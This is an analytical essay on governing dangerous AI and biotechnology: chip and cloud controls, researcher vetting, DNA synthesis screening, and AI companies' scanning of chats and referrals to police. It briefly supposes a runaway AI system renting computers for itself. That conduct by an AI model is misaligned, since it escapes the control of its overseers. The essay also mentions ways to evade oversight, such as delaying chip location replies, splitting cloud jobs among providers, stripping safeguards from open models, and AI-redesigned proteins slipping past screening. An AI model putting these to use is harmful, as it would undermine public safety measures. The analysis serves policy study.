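The most far-reaching proposals for AI come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Its paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists measures governments might need if they decided to stop dangerous AI development, including four that concern research.

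| Measure | What it would involve | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking personnel | Following where key researchers are and whom they work for, to make sure they have not joined a secret project | High |
| Banning lines of research | Identifying and prohibiting work on algorithms that is too dangerous or destabilising | Medium |
| Monitoring research | Watching researchers' computers and activities for breaches of the rules | Medium |
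| Restricting AI systems | Telling models not to help speed up AI research | High |

A high grade means there is no technological obstacle, and a medium grade means the measure would take significant effort. The grades do not account for law or politics. For example, a government could use existing technology to find out where a few hundred people work, but a democracy would need a very good reason to do so.

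Barnett and colleagues would rely mainly on controlling AI chips. They consider limits on research as well because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, there would be six halvings in four years, and a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take

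10²⁶ / 2⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

After eight years, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 2.4 × 10²² to restrict the same capabilities, and the authorities would have to watch far smaller computers to enforce it. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers but accept that this may be impossible if the computing needed for dangerous AI falls far enough.

This argument is sound but incomplete, because a limit on chips would also slow progress in algorithms. Researchers discover many algorithmic improvements by running large experiments, which require chips. Barnett and colleagues themselves think that an early worldwide halt to making new AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without restrictions on research. The case for monitoring researchers is therefore strongest if governments act late, when the world already has plenty of chips.

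### Vetting staff and licensing the profession

Less drastic proposals would vet only the staff of leading AI companies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, recommended that companies give fewer people access to a model's weights and set up programmes to detect insider threats. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. According to the indictment, Google hired him in 2019 and the copying began in 2022. A background check when he was hired could not have found evidence of the alleged copying, which is why the nuclear programmes keep evaluating people after they start.

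An AI company could apply similar scrutiny to the employees who can copy the weights of its best models or switch off its safety monitoring. This group would be small and clearly defined, and the company could log what they do on its systems without reading their medical records. But vetting would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because no human ordered it.

A professional licence would cover more people but be less demanding for each of them. Doctors must pass examinations and follow a code of conduct, and a medical board can revoke their licences. Texas began licensing engineers in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school killed about 300 people. The main benefit of licensing AI engineers would be to give them a strong reason to refuse reckless orders, since obeying could end their careers. Whistleblower laws protect people who report danger but don't oblige anyone to refuse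 such orders. Licensing would not catch many would-be terrorists, who could pass an examination as easily as anyone else.

American licensing boards introduced a professional examination for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers had asked for the licence. A legal requirement would create demand, but licensing also requires agreement on what competent practice looks like. Examiners would have to decide what an AI engineer must know to work safely, and experts don't yet agree on how to make a powerful model safe.

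### Whom and what would the rules cover?

AI research is a far larger field than select-agent work. NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025, most of them with several authors. Barnett and colleagues would track only "key" researchers, but it is hard to know in advance who they are. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and one of them was an undergraduate on an internship.

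The same paper shows how hard it would be to ban dangerous lines of research. It tested the transformer mainly on translation between languages, so an official in 2017 would have had no obvious reason to stop the work. Training models on human feedback raises a different difficulty. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful and profitable. A ban on research that advances AI might have stopped this work, or might have let it through under an exemption for safety research.

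Bans are easier to write when the dangerous technique is narrow. Bostrom gives the example of laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make it easier to produce bomb material in a small plant. He thinks the world would lose little by discouraging it, because its benefit, slightly cheaper nuclear energy, would not make up for the risk. An AI equivalent might be a ban on training models specifically to design pathogens, which would not affect most researchers.

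Vague rules would do much more damage to universities. A doctoral student who could not tell whether a thesis on efficient training was legal might choose another subject. Monitoring researchers' computers would also expose unpublished ideas, private correspondence and students' work to officials. A 1985 presidential directive says the results of federally funded basic research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify work that needs to be secret. A ban on broad areas of AI research would reverse that presumption of openness.

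Secrecy can also reveal that a secret project exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. Tracking AI researchers might reveal secret projects in the same way, if a group of leading specialists suddenly stopped publishing or disappeared from their employers. This is probably the best argument for tracking researchers, and tracking most of them would require little more than public information.

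### Foreign-born researchers

Vetting would burden immigrants most. The FBI automatically enrols every foreign-born applicant for pathogen work in an alert system run by the Department of Homeland Security, and unlawful immigration status was the most common reason for refusing applicants in 2024. Comparable rules for AI would affect a large part of the field's American workforce. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

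Driving researchers away can do a country more harm than good. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist sympathies. The US held him for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles.

Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many academics. Near the end of the campaign, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country. The survey may overstate how many would leave, because people who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and many who thought about leaving may stay.

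How many AI researchers would leave a country over a restriction depends on the rule. People who train frontier models need an employer with enormous computing resources, and few countries have such employers, so they might accept a background check. Theorists, who mainly need a desk and some colleagues, can move more easily. A national ban on algorithmic research could therefore push out the people it was meant to restrain, and another country would get their ideas.

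### How long would vetting help?

The main benefit of vetting researchers is extra time. Bostrom points out that screening laboratory staff helps only while a technique is too hard for an average person, and he would use that time to prepare more lasting protection.

Vetting researchers still seems able to delay misuse in biology. Few beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial completed the core tasks, so checks on trained staff still cover many of the people most able to make a dangerous virus. The delay may be much shorter in AI. Vetting the staff who can reach a model's weights helps only until another developer publishes an equally capable model, which will happen sooner as training gets cheaper.

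## What can be controlled through chips, cloud computing and synthetic DNA?

Governments can prolong the delay from vetting by controlling what outsiders would have to buy to build an equally capable AI model.

A chokepoint is a scarce input with few suppliers that a state can use to control a technology. Inspectors can watch the few plants that enrich uranium or produce plutonium, so they don't search garages for nuclear bombs. Cannabis has no chokepoint because anyone can grow it from seed under a lamp, so governments that tried to suppress it ended up searching homes and pockets.

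Controls on nuclear bomb materials have lasted for eighty years because bomb-makers have no substitute for highly enriched uranium or plutonium, few plants make them, and such plants are hard to hide. Several states have got around the controls anyway, but no terrorist group is known to have done so. Laser isotope separation, which Bostrom would discourage, could seriously weaken the controls.

### From the chip factory to the data centre

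An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. There are also few suppliers. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their circuits. As of 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced were high-end data-centre chips, so a government could regulate these closely without regulating the chips in phones, cars and washing machines.

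Large AI projects are hard to hide because they use so many chips and so much power. According to O'Gara and colleagues, frontier developers typically train their models on many advanced chips, sometimes more than 100,000. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes.

Barnett and colleagues graded chip controls on the same scale they used for measures to monitor researchers. A low grade means that a measure has no working prototype and that important parts of it are still undefined.

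| Where | Measure | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Watching for new factories | High |
| Chip factories | Restricting equipment and materials | Medium |
| Chip factories | Inspecting what a factory makes | Medium |
| Sale | Tracking shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| After sale | Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Data centres | Moving AI chips into registered centres | Medium |
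| Data centres | Regular inspections and continuous monitoring | High |
| Inside the chip | Built-in monitoring or limits on use | Low |
| Homes and offices | Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

The measures with high grades mostly need paperwork and inspectors. A manufacturer would record the serial number and buyer of every chip, each data centre would register the chips it held, and an inspector would compare the two lists. If a company bought 50,000 chips and has 42,000 in its racks, the inspector knows that 8,000 are missing but not where they went.

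Chip factories are easier to monitor than chips, because only a few dozen make the most advanced chips and each is enormous. Barnett and colleagues say that other countries could check from satellite images or electricity use that a factory had closed. Closing a factory would also stop it making chips for phones. Inspectors could instead check that it makes only authorised designs, but this is harder than confirming a closure.

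Delay makes AI computing capacity harder to track. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's capacity would grow tenfold in two years. If that forecast is right, a government that starts a register two years late will begin with ten times as much untracked capacity.

### Renting instead of buying

Developers can rent chips by the hour from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, so oversight has to cover data centres' customers as well as their owners. Cloud companies could run know-your-customer checks and, for large jobs, also check that the purpose is legitimate. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train certain large models. Barnett and colleagues suggest strong customer checks mainly for emergencies, to stop a runaway AI system from renting computers for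 itself. They don't grade how ready these checks are.

By a rough calculation, few cloud customers would need close attention today. The threshold in California's law is 10²⁶ operations. If a high-end chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training and costs $2 an hour to rent, a project of that size needs about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Very few customers spend that much, and a cloud company will already know a good deal about anyone who does.

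A customer who wanted to avoid attention could divide a large job among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a modest one. Someone would have to combine the companies' records to notice the pattern. This would turn a simple identity check into a central database of who is computing what, including many customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

### Controls inside the chip

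Hardware-enabled mechanisms are controls built into chips and networking equipment, sometimes with just a software update. They could let a regulator check how people use chips without stationing an inspector in every data centre.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server in a known place. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat any chip that might be in a forbidden place as if it were there.

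Chips could also keep signed records of how much computation they had done, which would let a developer prove that a project had stayed below a legal threshold. Another mechanism would limit how many other chips each chip could exchange data with, so that nobody could secretly join thousands of them into a supercomputer. This limit would become less useful if developers learned to train large models across many small, weakly connected groups of chips.

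The most powerful mechanism is a licence that the chip itself reads. The licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until the owner obtains another licence. Each licence works on only one chip and only once. Intel already uses a similar mechanism to sell extra functions on some of its chips.

Chip security normally protects the owner from thieves and spies, but with all these mechanisms the owner may be the attacker and can take the chip apart in a laboratory. A government that owns the chip can spend a great deal on doing this.

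O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that chip buyers may also fear for their trade secrets if chips send data to outsiders. They warn that a regulator with too much information and too much power to restrict use could hold back legitimate business or infringe personal freedoms. These risks depend on the mechanism. A location check reveals little more than a shipping address does, while a competitor could learn a lot about a company's methods from a detailed record of training. A licence reveals almost nothing, but whoever issues it can switch off the computers of a company or a newspaper. O'Gara and colleagues suggest research into licences issued jointly by several parties, which would make this power harder to abuse.

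### One order for synthetic DNA

A laboratory can send a DNA sequence to a supplier and receive the physical molecule in the post. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about this trade to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. By the mid-2000s, suppliers were voluntarily using software to screen orders. AI has made screening more important, because a pathogen designed on a computer is harmless until somebody makes the pathogen itself. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and the ability to use it.

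Suppose a scientist at a small vaccine company orders a gene from a dangerous virus. Many vaccines use a single viral protein, so the request may be innocent. The supplier first checks that the company exists, does this sort of work and employs the scientist. Software then compares the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins and flags a match.

A biologist on the supplier's staff now looks at the order. Many matches are false alarms, because dangerous germs share genes with harmless relatives. This one is real, so the biologist asks what the gene is for and whether the company has approved the work. If the answers are convincing, the supplier ships the gene and keeps a record; otherwise it refuses the order and may alert the authorities. The US health department's guidance, in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that suppliers check every recipient of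 such a sequence, since the buyer may not be the user.

Most customers order harmless DNA sequences and never notice the controls. Biologists work without supervision, and the government needs to watch only the suppliers.

According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers reported in October 2025 that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade DNA screening software in computer tests. The researchers had not shown that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies had sent out fixes before the study appeared. This is how the system should work, but somebody has to keep paying for updates.

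Even good screening will not stop every dangerous order. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent biological catastrophes. The targets are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and 90 per cent of those caught a given dangerous order, 72 per cent of suppliers would block it.

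An attacker who tried three suppliers at random would then have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one order through (1 − 0.72³ ≈ 0.63). But there would also be a 98 per cent chance that at least one supplier would refuse (1 − 0.28³ ≈ 0.98), so screening is much more valuable if suppliers report refusals quickly and the police follow them up. It also helps if attackers can't tell which suppliers are lax, and Monrad and colleagues include this uncertainty among their goals.

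### Who has to screen?

Under a change in US policy on 5 November 2026, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules. It was published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Certified suppliers must check their customers, use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules take full effect in October 2027, and an institution that breaks them could lose federal funding for up to five years.

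Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier, whether or not it screens orders. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to be using a federal grant, so the policy protects the public mainly if suppliers find it simpler to screen everyone. NTI notes that suppliers who serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress may not provide.

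Congress could extend the duty to all suppliers. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in favour of such laws, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The laws would put little burden on these AI companies, because DNA suppliers would do the screening. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed. Their support is more informative because their companies would have to do the work, although a legal duty would also help them compete with cheaper rivals that don't screen.

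The European Union does not yet have a general requirement to screen synthetic DNA orders. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act at the end of 2025, and Austrian politicians were still debating it in October 2026 (OTS, *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, 2026). Hospodářské noviny's *Biotech Act má zastavit odliv firem z Evropy* describes it as still going through the European Parliament. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty, because they want access to the American market.

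### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA itself instead of ordering it from a supplier. If these machines become common, a government that wants to control synthetic DNA will have to watch every laboratory that owns one, as well as the suppliers.

The new American policy tries to prevent this by putting the check inside the machine. Federally funded laboratories may buy only synthesisers that will not print a sequence until verified screening software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Like a licence inside an AI chip, this check is vulnerable because the owner has the machine and can tamper with it.

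The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older DNA synthesisers or offer trade-ins but doesn't require them to. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in use, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). She also points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, so she regards screening as only one of several protections.

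### How a chokepoint erodes

Chips are a good chokepoint only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability threefold every year. A project that takes 10²⁶ operations today would after five years take

10²⁶ / 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations.

The table applies the earlier assumptions about chip speed and rental prices to that project.

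| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for a 90-day project | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $140 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | $15 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 130 | $570,000 |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 | $21,000 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1 | $2,400 |

At the start, only governments and large companies could afford the project, and an inspector could find it from its electricity bill. After five years, many universities and medium-sized companies could afford it, and the chips would use no more power than a large shop. After ten years, the project would need only one chip, drawing about as much power as a hairdryer, and hundreds of millions of people could afford it. To keep control of the same capability, a government would have to check students and hobbyists as carefully as it now checks frontier developers.

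The rate of improvement is very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of a halving about every eight months has a range of 5 to 14 months. After five years, the project would need about 1,600 chips at the slow end of that range and only eight at the fast end. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, the project would need 31 chips after five years.

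The erosion may be slower than this. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the past improvement in algorithms appeared only in large projects, and that small models had gained far less. If they are right, new algorithms would help someone with a handful of chips less than the table suggests. The table also leaves out the cost of salaries, data and failed experiments. On the other hand, it assumes that chips never get faster or cheaper, although they have done both for decades.

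### Open-weight models

Most people will never need to train a model, because someone else may publish a trained model's weights. Running such an open-weight model takes far less computing power than training it, and users can often remove its safeguards.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. A year earlier it had found lags of between 5 and 22 months, depending on the test. It used different methods for the two estimates, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the gap is closing. The lag may also be longer for dangerous skills than for the standard tests that every developer tries to do well on.

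Even a lag of 22 months is much shorter than the five or ten years in the table. The protection that the chip chokepoint gives the public therefore depends heavily on whether anyone who can train a dangerous model is free to publish it. Barnett and colleagues give limits on open release a high grade for readiness, and most of the plans they assess rely on such limits. These limits would hurt researchers and small companies that use open models because they can study and adapt them and keep their data private.

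Once a dangerous model is public, monitoring chip factories and data centres is no longer the right way to control it. Access would have spread from a few companies to perhaps 100 million people, of whom Bostrom guesses about 100 would be attackers. The exemption that Barnett and colleagues hope to give consumer computers might then lapse, and monitoring those computers is among the measures they rate lowest.

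How long a publicly released AI model stays dangerous depends on what it can do. In computer security, defenders can use newer models to repair the flaws that an older public model finds, so the older model becomes less dangerous. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen stays dangerous until vaccines or clean air reduce the threat from that pathogen. But that person still needs DNA, equipment and materials, so suppliers who screen their customers could stop some attacks even after the model is available to everyone.

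## What would be asked of the public?

Controls on suppliers require almost nothing of ordinary people. If those controls fail, or a dangerous AI model is already public, somebody has to check the users. The checks could range from a glance at a driving licence to a camera that people wear all day. Several of the less intrusive ones already exist.

### Showing identification

Anyone who buys the decongestant pseudoephedrine in an American pharmacy has to show photo identification and sign a logbook, because the drug can also be used to make methamphetamine at home. A 2005 federal law limits how much each person can buy. In the European Union, members of the public cannot buy strong hydrogen peroxide, nitric acid and some other ingredients of explosives unless their country grants them a licence. Sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

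These checks take buyers a few minutes and reveal only what they bought. They are also fairly easy to get around. American police found less than half as many methamphetamine laboratories in 2007 as in 2004, but the number had roughly doubled by 2010, largely because producers recruited groups of people who each bought the legal maximum. The man who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011 had registered a farming business to buy fertiliser without arousing suspicion. An identity check discourages casual misuse and gives the police a record to follow, but it is a weak defence against someone who plans for months.

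### Verified access to powerful AI

AI companies have begun to apply the same idea to particular functions of a model. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber. An unverified user who asks for advanced help with finding security flaws may get a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. A user who has proved their identity gets fewer refusals, and professional defenders can apply for more permissive versions. Anthropic opened a similar programme for professional security testers in April 2026, and it offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

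Both companies have similar arrangements for biology. OpenAI announced special access for vetted life-science institutions when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic can exempt vetted customers from some of its biological filters. A vaccine researcher may need answers that the companies would not give to an unvetted user.

The benefit depends on how many people the scheme keeps out. If one person in a million is an attacker, as Bostrom guesses, a function open to a billion users would reach about 1,000 attackers. If only 100,000 verified people could use it, the expected number would be 0.1. Most people would never notice the restriction, because few want to break into a network or modify a virus.

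Verifying someone's identity doesn't show what they intend to do, so the companies also ask about employers and purposes. This favours people at well-known institutions over students, freelancers and researchers in poor countries. A private company makes the decision, and rejected applicants cannot appeal to a public authority.

### Real names online

China requires identification for most online services. Under its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, companies must obtain a user's real identity before they provide internet access or messaging or let the user publish anything. Users can still go by nicknames with one another. Most people register with a phone number, and since December 2019 anyone taking out a new number has had to have their face scanned. Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended identity checks to services that generate text, images and video with AI.

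In July 2025 the government added a voluntary national online identity. People register once with a state system and receive a code that they can give to websites instead of their name. The code keeps personal details from companies, but could let the state see which services each person uses.

Real-name rules make it easier to find the author of a dangerous message, but they don't help anyone spot the message in the first place. They also create large stores of personal data. From 2007, South Korea required people to prove their identity before commenting on large websites. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one internet company, and the following year the Constitutional Court struck the rule down, partly because it had not clearly reduced illegal posts.

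### How a conversation reaches the police

To learn what users intend, a company has to examine what they write. OpenAI already does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure, which has four stages:

1. Automated systems scan conversations. Some are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "possible threat", and others compare uploaded files with known illegal ones.
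2. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. Investigators assess the few cases that suggest serious real-world harm against a set of criteria, and consult mental health experts on difficult ones.
4. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

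The user does not have to name a target, a weapon or a date. Banned users can appeal.

Anthropic also combines automated detection with human review. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* quotes Anthropic's privacy policy on disclosure to the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the company's earlier threshold.

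| Company and date | Harm that justifies telling the police | Must it be imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Serious physical harm to others | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Harm to others | Yes, and credible |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not stated |

OpenAI loosened its threshold in eight months. It removed the words "serious physical" and now says it refers such cases, rather than that it "may" refer them. In 2025 it also said it did not report users who might harm only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

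Anthropic's wording is the broadest, because it includes property and doesn't mention imminence. But a privacy policy sets out what a company allows itself to do, which may be much more than its reviewers do in practice. Anthropic has not explained its criteria, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI*. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of the two companies is quicker to call the police.

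OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement have become far more common. The company made over 200 between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), compared with about 15 to 30 a year previously, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation reported in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. At the 2026 rate, it would make over 800 a year, more than 25 times as many as before. Rijo notes that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or how many conversations it had scanned. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not said which figures the report will contain.

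A referral also avoids the safeguards that apply when the police request a conversation. Under OpenAI's (2026) rules for government requests, American police normally need a warrant to obtain the content of a conversation, and the company tells the user before handing it over. Emergencies are the main exception. In the first half of 2026, governments made 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI volunteered more cases in three months than the 174 governments requested in those six months, and no judge had to approve the referrals.

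Both totals are far smaller than the 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse that OpenAI sent to the American clearing house for such material in the same six months. Software can recognise a known illegal image by its digital fingerprint, but it cannot recognise a plan for murder that way. Fazl Barez, a safety researcher at Oxford, told TechCentral.ie that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist working out a fictional murder from somebody planning a real one. He thinks only a pattern across several conversations can reveal a credible threat, which means a company has to keep and compare more of what each user writes.

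### Too little in Canada, too much in Florida?

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged the account of a user in British Columbia who had described gun violence over several days. Mint reports that some employees took this as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge.

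According to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*, OpenAI has said it saw no evidence of an imminent attack when it closed the account, and that it would have told the police under its later guidelines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April.

Western Standard's *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting survivor files civil suit against OpenAI* reported that a survivor's family sued OpenAI in Vancouver in March. Other families sued in California, and witnesses announced 30 more lawsuits at the start of September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) quotes David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blaming OpenAI for walking away from mediation.

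The province itself sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, according to a Canadian Press report in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* wrongly gives the date as February, the month of the shooting. The province accuses OpenAI of negligence, selling a defective product, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and asserts that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack.

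That may be true, but nobody can be sure. Canadian police said they had visited the home several times before the shooting over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns that they later returned. A call from OpenAI would have given them an important new fact about someone they already knew.

The decision also looks clearer in hindsight than it did in 2025. Mint reports that at a meeting that summer, OpenAI staff discussed a Texas teenager who had role-played shooting his teachers and classmates and uploaded a map of his school. The company did not report him either, and employees know of no violence by him since. The legal team argued for more user privacy, and the company said that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person and their family. Lawyers for the Tumbler Ridge families allege a less flattering motive, that "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands".

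Anthropic made the opposite choice in Florida and reported a threat to the police. On 26 September 2026, according to the arrest report, a user wrote to its chatbot Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, and a reviewer judged the threat credible. Officers arrested a woman at her home, and she now faces a felony charge.

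Wilkins (2026) notes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the woman said she had used Claude as a diary and apparently did not know that employees could read it. When OpenAI first disclosed its own referrals in 2025, Al-Sibai reported widespread anger that the company was scanning private conversations. The civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes has argued that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights.

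The charge raises an odd legal problem, because Florida's law covers a threat sent or posted "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". If Anthropic's reviewer was the only other person who could view the threat, the monitoring may have turned a private outburst into a crime.

Both criticisms concern where a company sets its threshold for reporting users to the police. A lower threshold might have led OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge user, but it would also send police to the homes of more people who are fantasising, writing fiction or venting. Press reports of other referrals and threats in 2026 give some idea of how much these cases vary.

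| Place | Chatbot | Alleged threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, March | ChatGPT | To kill a former girlfriend | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Espírito Santo, Brazil | ChatGPT | To kill his son and attack police | 54 days in custody, then an electronic tag; he denies guilt |
| San Antonio, Texas, August | Claude | To shoot at a primary school | Felony charge |
| San Francisco, August | Claude | Against Anthropic's chief executive | No arrest |
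| Namyangju, South Korea, November | Claude | To bomb Anthropic's headquarters | Police searched his home and found nothing |

The man in South Korea told police he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke because its answers annoyed him, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). Anthropic was the target of the threat and also decided whether to report it. Caution is understandable when somebody threatens to send explosives to an office, but that is also when an outside check would be most useful.

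These cases involve guns, bombs and personal grudges, and none involves a pathogen or any other means of killing thousands. They suggest that scanning can catch people who announce their intentions, and this may well save lives. But they are poor evidence that it would catch a careful attacker who asks innocent-looking technical questions and never mentions harming anyone.

### A legal duty to report

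In most of these cases the company chose whether to call the police, but a law could take away that choice. Since a 1976 court decision, therapists in California have had a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, and many other states have similar rules.

Two law professors told TechCentral.ie that the comparison between chatbots and therapists is imperfect. Bryan Choi said that under current law a chatbot does not have the "special relationship" with a user that a therapist has with a patient. Chinmayi Sharma said that therapists are trained to assess threats and are accountable to a licensing board, and that neither is true of AI companies. She also expects biased software to flag members of minorities more often.

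Existing laws offer two narrower models. American companies must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but they do not have to look for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear how far this applies to a private conversation with a chatbot.

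Requiring companies to report threats their staff have already seen would change little at OpenAI, which says it does this anyway. But it would bind less careful companies, and a legislature would publicly set the threshold for reporting. Requiring companies to search for threats would be much more intrusive, because every company would have to scan every user.

Either duty could lead to too many reports. If the law punishes a failure to report but not a mistaken report, a cautious company will report anything doubtful. American banks, which have this incentive to report suspicious payments, filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year. Some experts therefore want an independent body to assess flagged conversations, without learning the user's name unless it finds a credible threat. That would add a step in an emergency but take the decision away from a company that fears a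 lawsuit whichever way it decides.

### Monitoring personal computers

All of this works only when a conversation passes through a company. When somebody runs an open-weight model on a computer at home, no company sees the questions. A government that wanted to see them would need software on that computer, and the few attempts at something similar have gone badly.

In 2009 China ordered manufacturers to include a filtering program called Green Dam with every new personal computer sold from 1 July. Researchers at the University of Michigan found flaws in the program that let any website the user visited take control of the computer. The government postponed the rule the day before it took effect and never enforced it nationally. From 2017, police in Xinjiang, where the state had far more coercive power, made many residents install a phone app that checked their files against a list of forbidden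 ones.

In 2021 Apple announced a much more limited version, in which iPhones would check photographs against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its storage service. Security researchers objected that a government could add other images to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

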